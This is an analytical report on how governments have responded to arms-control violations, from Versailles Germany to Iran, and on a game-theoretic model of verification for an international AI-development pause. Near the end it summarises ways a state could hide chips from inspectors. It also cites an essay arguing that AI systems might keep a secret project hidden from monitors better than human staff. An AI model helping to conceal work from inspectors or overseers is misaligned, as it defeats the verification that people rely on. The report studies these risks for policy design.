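Threats to punish, sabotage or rearm all depend on governments acting once they know of a violation. Over the past century, governments have often known and done little. A would-be violator studying that history would ask whether other states carried out their threats and whether the cheat had to give up what it gained.

Two broad assessments reach similar conclusions, though their writers lean in different directions. Roberts found few examples of restored compliance except where a regime had changed, as in Russia. Koch and colleagues, in a 2018 study of four violations, found that only one had ended peacefully. Roberts worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. He supported arms control and feared that Iraq and North Korea would discredit it. Koch and colleagues wrote for the National Institute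 for Public Policy, with Pentagon funding, and advised the United States to "verify but still don't trust". Both of their senior reviewers, Robert Joseph and Keith Payne, had served in George W. Bush's administration.

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles took effect in January 1920. It cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany at any time. The army began evading the treaty almost at once. It abolished the General Staff and recreated it as a "Troops Office". Krupp's engineers designed tanks and called them tractors, and German pilots trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union.

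The Allies missed some of Germany's violations but found a good deal. In December 1924 their control commission reported that Germany was rebuilding the General Staff, training volunteers and keeping excess equipment. Two years later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the violations in parliament. The Allies had long known about everything he described except the secret work with the Soviets, and nothing came of his speech.

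When the Allies threatened to occupy German territory in 1920 and 1921, Germany gave in to most of their demands. But Britain thought the treaty too harsh and worried more about communism, and France became unwilling to act without Britain. The Allies withdrew from the northern Rhineland in January 1926, 13 months after the commission's report, and disbanded the commission a year later with most of the disputes unresolved. They do not seem to have seriously considered economic sanctions, since they were trying to ease Germany's reparations.

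Hitler renounced the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles in March 1935. In June Britain signed an agreement that allowed him a navy 35 per cent the size of its own, including submarines. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France was ready to act only if Britain joined it, and Britain referred the matter to the League of Nations. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action would have succeeded quickly. The French did not know this because they greatly overestimated German strength, a mistake Hitler encouraged.

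Germany kept everything it had gained by cheating, although the Allies had ten years to respond between their commission's report and Hitler's announcement.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. Within months, the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, probably since 1989. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it later suspended its withdrawal. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April, so the agency had detected and reported the problem within about a year of starting inspections.

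In May the Council called on North Korea to comply, but going further looked very risky. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. China had ruled out sanctions. Roberts writes that the Agreed Framework of October 1994 was widely seen as the only alternative to a war that neither China nor Russia would support. North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the Americans, said sanctions helped persuade the North Koreans. If he was right, pressure helped secure a freeze that lasted eight years.

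The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States learned that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, 14 years after the inspectors had found the discrepancy. The Security Council imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme five days later and repeatedly tightened them. The sanctions eventually hurt. Chinese imports from North Korea fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures. By then the country had tested six devices, and outside estimates have since put its arsenal at around 50 warheads. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing ones.

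Of all these violators, North Korea has been punished the longest after finishing a forbidden project, and it has kept the bomb. Its rulers may consider the weapons worth the sanctions. But disarming under pressure might now seem more dangerous to them than never having had a bomb, so their refusal to trade the weapons away does not prove that they would build them again.

### Pakistan

Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no treaty by building a bomb. Its case is evidence about whether the United States keeps up sanctions, but not about how treaty members enforce their rules.

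Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972. By early 1979 American officials had concluded that it was building a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, and in April the Carter administration cut off aid, as a 1976 law required. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States came to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Within weeks of the invasion Carter was offering $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to $3.2 billion over six years, and Congress waived the sanctions.

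In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify it, and the aid stopped. American officials had new evidence that Pakistan had made parts for a bomb, but many had believed for years that it could assemble one quickly. The more obvious change was the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan.

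Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a few weeks after India. The United States imposed new sanctions on both. Roberts reports that the Security Council's permanent members agreed on the restraint they wanted from the two countries, but that Washington found little or no support for economic penalties. The United States eased its own sanctions within months and waived most of the rest after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help.

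The United States withheld aid from Pakistan for roughly 13 of the 22 years between April 1979 and September 2001. It gave generous aid in the other nine, when Pakistan went from having an unfinished enrichment plant to being able to build a bomb. A government estimating the penalty it would face could conclude that its usefulness to Washington would matter more than its nuclear work.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

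The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, and the NATO allies endorsed the charge in December 2018. Russia denies it and says the missile flies no farther than 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. American intelligence officials say that flight tests began in the late 2000s and that Russia disguised the missile's purpose by firing it a long way from a fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for some missiles, and a shorter way from a mobile one.

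Inspections had already ended, in 2001. The treaty had provided for ten years of inspections after the two sides destroyed their missiles, which Koch and colleagues say seemed adequate or better at the time.

The Obama administration raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. In 2015 it considered economic measures and a range of military responses but took no publicly known action. Russia had begun to field the missile by early 2017. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August. The United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

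The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty was the sort of restorative measure that Iklé thought would not deter a cheat. It came five years after the public accusation and about a decade after the first tests. Russia kept its missile, the 9M729, and was free to build more of them openly. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at it. The withdrawal was also doubtful as a punishment, because American officials wanted such missiles in Asia to counter China, which had never been bound by the treaty.

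### The radar the Soviets gave up

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Because large radars take years to build and could guide a nationwide defence, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. In 1981 or 1982 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across its own territory. American intelligence found it in July 1983, and the United States complained within months. The Soviets claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space.

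Former Soviet officials have since explained that a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost at greater expense. They say the government knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, and it expected the Americans to notice but to treat the matter as a technicality. If so, near-certain detection failed to deter the Soviets because they expected no penalty.

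The Soviet Union faced little penalty for the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 1986 Reagan abandoned the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty in response to Soviet violations in general, but the United States took no measure aimed at the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements an essential condition for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty.

But the Americans refused every compromise. The Soviets offered to stop work if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain, to remove the equipment in return for a promise not to leave the treaty, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister admitted the violation. The United States later agreed in principle that Russia could turn what was left into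 a furniture factory.

This is the best example of a response that worked, because the Soviets kept nothing from the violation, but it took six years. Such radars usually take five to seven years to build, so this one would normally have been finished between 1986 and 1989, probably before Gorbachev gave way. American congressmen who visited in 1987 found construction at an early stage, which suggests that the delay in building it was partly luck. Koch and colleagues credit steady American pressure but add that the Soviets might have held out longer without Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military. The violation also offered only a modest gain if the officials are right that the Soviets chose the site to save money.

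### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq, another case in the 2018 study, fits Roberts's finding less neatly than he could have known in 2001. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq filed false declarations and obstructed inspectors for years. Roberts considered Iraq one of two great failures of enforcement, and partly blamed permanent members of the Council who were eager to resume oil trade.

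After the invasion of 2003, American-led investigators found that Iraq had destroyed virtually all of its banned weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 war. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein planned to revive the programmes once sanctions ended. Late punishment had probably achieved much of its purpose, though most governments thought it was failing. Iraq was still in breach because it would not prove what it had destroyed, and the United States and its allies went to war over the weapons.

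South Africa dismantled six finished nuclear bombs around 1990, as the apartheid government was preparing to share power. South Africa had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the bombs did not violate it, but its decision to dismantle them supports the idea that states give up such weapons when their politics change.

### Iran and the one-year clock

The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials had estimated that Iran was two or three months away. The deal also set deadlines for the other parties.

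Iran could delay an inspection of a suspicious site for at most 24 days. The deal's dispute procedure could then take up to 35 days. After that, UN sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A suspicion could therefore bring back sanctions within about 89 days, which left nine months for the sanctions to hurt Iran or for governments to try something faster. Iran would also have needed more time to turn the uranium into a weapon. The automatic return of sanctions addressed the problem Iklé had foreseen, that governments would not agree to impose sanctions or maintain them.

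The arrangement was based on the assumption that Iran would be the one to break the deal. In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits openly, arguing that the other side had broken its promises. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. By 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

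Other governments knew about most of Iran's breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal at once, because Iran announced them. Britain, France and Germany hoped to revive the deal and waited until 28 August 2025 to start restoring UN sanctions, a few weeks before their right to do so was due to expire. The sanctions returned 30 days later, as the deal provided, but more than six years after Iran first exceeded its limits. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

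By then Israel and the United States had used force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which sanctions had not done.

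The strikes also made it much harder to know what Iran is doing. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. In a confidential report of November 2026, seen by Reuters, the IAEA admits that it does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency also does not know what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that inspectors count as enough for one bomb. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. That is reassuring about the sites the agency can see from above, but Iran might have a small plant elsewhere.

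On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Accounts differ on the extent of attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in this war. La Nouvelle Tribune, a newspaper in Benin, reports that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were attacked again, while *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*, in The Times of Israel, reports no major strikes on them since June 2025.

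A June memorandum between the United States and Iran would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and would have waived American sanctions without ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Neither the memorandum nor talks in September brought the two sides closer, according to *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*, a summary of agency reports by the Albanian outlet Albeu. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions had been met. At an IAEA board meeting days later, the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran blames the attacks for the standoff.

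At the start of December, Trump said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, and the US navy was still blockading the country, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*. On 4 December, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was ready for dialogue. The same day, Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes after it formed a new government, according to *Iran War Day 280* in The American Conservative, a magazine generally opposed to American military intervention.

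Iran has no known nuclear bomb. It has lost most of its enrichment plants but may still have the uranium. Its case supports the view that a treaty can buy time, since the limits held until the United States left the agreement. The case is a poor test of whether the threat of sanctions deters violations, because the United States imposed sanctions while Iran was complying. Force quickly destroyed buildings, but nobody yet knows whether it prevented a bomb or led Iran to build one in secret.

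### What these cases cannot tell us

All of these governments went ahead with a forbidden or disputed project. Governments that considered one and held back left no violation to study, which is the selection effect Miller describes for sanctions. Koch and colleagues concede that their sample may look skewed, but reply that agreements nobody has violated are rare. They are counting agreements, though, and deterrence affects the decisions of individual governments. If three of a treaty's 190 members cheat, the treaty counts as violated, although 187 members have kept it. Most of the 187 probably never wanted to cheat, so counting them all as successes for deterrence would be just as wrong.

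The best evidence of deterrence would be records showing that a government wanted a banned capability, believed it could finish before anyone could stop it, and gave up because of what would happen afterwards. The testimony about Krasnoyarsk is the right kind of evidence because it covers what the violators expected, but those officials expected to get away with it.

Researchers could also look at how other governments reacted to each punishment. If late penalties deter, governments tempted to build a bomb should have become more cautious after the heavy sanctions on North Korea in 2017, especially those with a lot of trade to lose. They should have become bolder after the sanctions on Pakistan lapsed in 1981. But so few governments have been tempted that the comparison may never be conclusive, and some may have learned from North Korea that a country with a bomb does not get invaded.

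### Too late, too costly or overtaken by other interests

The injured parties may fail to stop a violation because they respond too late, because a response would harm them more than they will accept, or because something else comes to matter more to them. Lateness explains the least in these cases, since other governments had time to act. They knew about the German violations ten years before Hitler announced rearmament, about North Korea's plutonium 14 years before its first nuclear test, and about Pakistan's enrichment plant 19 years before its nuclear tests.

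The danger of responding mattered most in North Korea, where the alternative to a deal might have been war, and in the Rhineland, where the French believed a response would lead to war. Other interests determined the response to Pakistan and weakened enforcement against Iraq. Several reasons shaped the response to Russia, since European governments wanted to save the INF Treaty and a few more Russian missiles did not seem an emergency.

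States that put off a difficult response can also lose the chance to respond effectively. France could probably have expelled the German troops from the Rhineland in 1936, but doing so would have been far harder two or three years later. The United States considered bombing one North Korean reactor in 1994. By 2017, North Korea had long-range missiles and had tested a nuclear bomb.

The remedy depends on why governments fail to respond. Better inspections help only if governments would otherwise learn of a violation too late. If responding is too burdensome, they need less burdensome options. If their interests may change, they need commitments that are hard to drop, such as the automatic return of sanctions in the Iran deal, though a government still had to be willing to use it.

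Someone detected each of these violations before it was complete, so the closest evidence about late punishment comes from North Korea after 2006 and Pakistan after 1990. Both faced penalties once they could build a bomb, and neither gave up the bomb. North Korea's penalty may have been heavy enough to deter most other governments, but Pakistan's was not. The threat of late punishment therefore seems most credible against a country whose help nobody needs.

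| Case | Work began | Others knew | What others did | What the violator kept | Main reason for a weak response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1920 | Largely by 1924 | Withdrew troops in 1926 and inspectors in 1927, protested in 1935 and 1936 | All its gains | Other interests, then fear of war |
| Pakistan (no treaty breach) | 1972 | By early 1979 | Cut aid in 1979, restored it in 1981, cut it again in 1990, waived most sanctions from 2001 | Nuclear weapons | Other interests |
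| Soviet radar | 1981–82 | July 1983 | Protested within months and pressed until 1989 | Nothing | Response succeeded after six years |
| North Korea | About 1989 | 1992 | Made a deal in 1994, imposed UN sanctions from 2006 | Around 50 warheads | Cost, and China's opposition |
| Russia's 9M729 | Late 2000s | By 2013 | Accused Russia in 2014, left the treaty in 2019 | The missile | Cost and other interests |
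| Iran | Exceeded the 2015 limits from 2019 | Almost at once | Bombed plants in June 2025, restored UN sanctions that September, went to war in 2026 | Possibly 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium, no known bomb | Hopes of reviving the deal |

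## How much time an AI agreement leaves for a response

The Allies had ten years to respond to German rearmament after their inspectors reported it, and the Security Council had 14 years to prevent North Korea's first nuclear test. An agreement to pause AI development might leave less than a year to respond. That time could shrink even if every country complies, because countries that stop improving their models may keep installing chips.

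*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how fast that could happen. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines that a leading country and a follower agree to a 36-month pause, in which both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. The pause begins when the leader's best model can automate machine-learning engineering and the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader can respond by restarting its own programme, but it must do so before the follower catches up.

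### Why the time shrinks

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is copying methods the leader has already discovered. Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because less remains to copy. Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap through diffusion and another 2.5 units through its own research. It starts at 12.5 units a month, which would close the gap in 8 months. But its pace falls to 7.5 units a month by the halfway point, and it takes about 16 months to catch up.

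In Gan's baseline, a follower that breaks out at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted six months ahead, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. Research speeds up only with the square root of computing, so the follower's own research doubles in speed each year. With the same visible gap between the two countries, the follower needs 8.61 months to catch up if it breaks out in month 12 of the pause, and only 5.74 months if it breaks out in month 24.

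A fixed inspection standard would therefore stop working partway through the pause. Suppose the agreement promises detection within a year, which is roughly fast enough at the start. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later, the inspectors have met their standard, but the follower had caught up more than a month before detection.

### How much detection deters

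In this example, the catch-up time is the breakout time, T. To find out how good the monitoring must be, Gan gives each country a payoff for each possible outcome of the pause.

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan derives these payoffs from simpler guesses. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Developing the technology reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

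If the leader discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and the violator ends up in the race, with 1.0. If q is the chance of timely detection, violating is worth 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q on average. That is no better than the 2.5 from complying when

q ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter. The condition is the same as C > G(1 − p)/p, where the gain G is 0.7 and the penalty C, the violator's loss when the pause collapses into a race, is 1.5. Unlike Iklé's cheater, Gan's violator would lose a good deal from that collapse, so a merely restorative response can deter it.

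Gan assumes that monitors discover a secret project at a constant average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383. To reach that chance in a 12-month window, m must be about 0.032. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a project that needs only 12 months.

### Deterring an attempt and stopping one

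The same monitoring would do little to stop a government that went ahead anyway. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating under Gan's assumptions, but a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government might try if it misjudged the odds or valued control more than Gan assumes. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the chance of timely detection needed to deter would rise from 32 to 50 per cent.

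Stopping attempts costs much more than deterring them. To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the monitors would have to find projects at a rate of 0.19 a month, six times the rate that deters. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the detection rate, which comes to 5.2, but the gain from pausing instead of racing is only 1.5. Monitoring would have to become about 70 per cent cheaper before either country would pay for it.

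Thirty-two per cent may be adequate for a treaty that can survive an occasional breach, but it would not satisfy MIRI's researchers, who think one successful breach could be fatal.

### When the pause stops being worth its cost

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause, and monitoring at rate m costs 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent only if the window is at least 0.383 × 18 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower's catch-up time is shorter than this, monitoring strong enough to deter costs more than the pause is worth.

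| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value in the last column has to exceed the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. Gan finds that it does until month 18.9. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

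In the baseline, the response time is zero. If restarting takes one month, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it takes two months, to 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months because the catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month each month. At that rate, a four-month response time would end the agreement around month 4. A government that needed more than about five months to respond could not start the pause on these terms.

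Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause workable until month 31.8. After that, too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a breakout to succeed. If the cost doubles, the pause never starts. Gan also considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research, with checks that they do it. This makes the pause safer and more valuable, and extends it to month 25.5.

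### Rivals that are nearly equal

The United States and China may be more evenly matched than Gan's two countries. The follower in the baseline depends on copying, and the leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7 per cent of its compute. A follower with more compute would erase the same six-month lead much faster. If the rivals were already level, any secret advance would put the violator ahead at once, so Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive.

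| Rival | Response window at the start (months) | Window at month 12 | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 8.61 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.37 | Never |
| Level, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 3.26 | Never |
| Level, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 7.02 | 12.4 |
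| Level, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 11.24 | 22.8 |

Against a rival with equal compute, a six-month lead requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement under these conditions possible at the start, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months.

Finke put the American lead at about seven months. Gan calculates that, without diffusion, a pause can begin only if the leader is at least 7.3 months ahead of a rival with half its compute, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. A seven-month lead would be slightly too short against the first rival but long enough against the second, so misjudging China's compute by a factor of two could change whether a pause can begin.

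### Whether the leader would restart

All of this depends on the leader restarting development when it discovers a breakout, even though that means joining a dangerous race. In Gan's payoffs, the leader gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. Restarting recovers a half share of control, which adds 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, while extra development and added risk to survival subtract 0.8.

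The threat to restart the race weakens as racing becomes more dangerous. With the other values unchanged, waiting is the better choice once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53 per cent. A government that believed MIRI's warnings would therefore have trouble convincing a rival that it would restart, which is one reason to prefer sabotage as a response.

Gan's own simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent in a race from the start, compared with 40 per cent in the payoff table, and at 2.3 per cent if both countries complete the 36-month pause. With those figures, the leader would not restart during the first six months, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then works until month 10.4. With a much lower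 estimate of the danger, 28 per cent in a race, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Both of the alternatives Gan tests drastically shorten the baseline figure of 18.9 months, which comes from a middling level of risk.

### What the calculation cannot settle

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a single-author working paper whose numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the pace of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, and chose the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the result. The conclusion that a pause with growing compute leaves less and less time to respond is much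 more secure than the dates, because it follows from fairly simple assumptions and holds in every variation Gan tried that started with any time to respond.

Gan also assumes that discoveries are always true and public, so nobody restarts on a false alarm. Gan counts only money and effort as the cost of monitoring, and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's argument that the openness needed to check compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

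Gan assumes that nobody can respond after a breakout succeeds. This keeps the game simple, but it means that only timely detection can deter, so the game can't be used to test the view that later punishment works. Its payoffs still show how much punishment would be needed. If the others could reliably impose a penalty worth 0.35 on a successful violator, its payoff would fall from 3.2 to 2.85. The critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to about 3.8, and the pause would stay workable until month 31.8, the end of the period the game covers. A reliable penalty of more than 0.7 would deter without any timely detection. These penalties are small compared with the 4 that control is assumed to be worth, but a country with the better AI might be able to prevent others from imposing even that much.

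Gan also treats drawing level with the frozen leader as a decisive success, which the simulation gives some reason to doubt. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits for all 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts with three years of additional chips and is first to reach the final milestone, a model better than human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If getting there first is what matters, the follower gains nothing decisive and has little reason to cheat. The shrinking window matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it against the leader's military or computer networks before the leader recovered.

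### How long a secret project could stay hidden

In Gan's example the computers already exist, but a violator that had to build a hidden data centre would need more time. The four-month record that Finke cites for building a frontier data centre comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. For a site drawing a gigawatt of power, the fastest planned time is 12 months. If the follower began building in month 24 and could start training only when it finished, the time it needs to catch up would rise from 5.74 months to roughly 10 with a four-month build, or 18 with a 12-month build. Secret construction would presumably take longer. A country that built the site before the agreement took effect would avoid this delay, as would one that misused its declared data centres.

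*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists ways a country could hide undeclared chips from inspectors. It could keep them among the declared chips in a server room, put them in a secret room, or move them during an inspection to an area the inspectors will not visit again. Cameras and checks on equipment leaving the building would make this harder.

Construction also gives the other parties their best chance to notice a violation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data centre already operating under the sea could potentially escape detection completely. Other governments would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, if they watched the small fleet of ships that lay power cables and the yards that make pressure vessels.

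This does not fit Gan's steady rate of discovery very well. In Gan's example, a project that has escaped notice for a year is as likely to be found in the next month as it was in its first. If discovery happens mostly during construction, a project that gets through that stage may stay hidden indefinitely. But a discovery during construction comes early, when the injured party still has nearly all of the catch-up time to respond. A 32 per cent chance of detection concentrated in those months would be worth more than the same chance spread over the whole project.

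Power consumption might expose a large site, but not reliably. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that secret data centres may be hard to find, and would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onward. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to run a site of that size without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a government could split a large training run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to watch quite small sites.

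*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that on the order of a million AI chips might be unaccounted for. Public information can link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and much of the remainder is probably traceable too. Hiding 100,000 H100s or their equivalent in one place would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

A million chips is far more than Gan's follower would need. If the leading country owned half of the 20.2 million chips, the follower would need 1.7 per cent of that half, or about 170,000. But the missing chips belong to many owners around the world, so one government may not control enough of them. The follower would also have to copy the leader's methods at the rate Gan assumes, since copying supplies most of its progress. Gan finds that halving that rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to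 14.9.

These estimates concern the size of a project that might stay hidden, but the time left for a response depends on how many months pass before someone finds it. That delay depends partly on how many people know about the project. Scher and Thiergart regard spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as some of the most practical ways to detect cheating. But *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay, argues that AI systems may keep secrets better than a human workforce. Human researchers on a secret weapons project face confinement and lie-detector tests, and some will want to leave. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know about the project, and detection could take longer while AI also shortened the breakout time.

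### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which contains a detailed proposal for a pause. *AI 2040* calls the proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it.

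In Gan's summary, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computers, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, while the longest-lasting of Gan's main variations remains workable for about 32 months. This comparison is loose because Gan stops the clock at a lower level of AI than Plan A does and considers a pause of only three years. Monitoring might also become much cheaper by 2035. But Gan's central point applies to Plan A if compute keeps growing during the pause, since a secret project started in 2039 would have much more compute than one started in 2035. Transparent research should help inspectors notice forbidden work, which shortens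 the detection delay, but it also gives a secret project more to copy, which shortens the breakout time.

The AI Futures Project is fairly confident about detection. Its plan assumes that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. The remaining 1 per cent of the 20.2 million chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU* would be about 200,000, well below the million or so that may be unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024, when they thought most detection methods would need years of research, though inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately.

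The project puts the chance that a secret programme would both stay hidden and move fast enough to win at under 10 per cent in its scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. With Gan's payoffs, a violator with a 10 per cent chance would expect 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.22, below the 2.5 from complying. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might sign, cheat and benefit even if its secret programme failed. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that counts only the chance of winning. In Gan's example, that benefit would raise the payoff of a violator caught in time. If it rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the chance of timely detection needed to deter would rise from 32 to 41 per cent.

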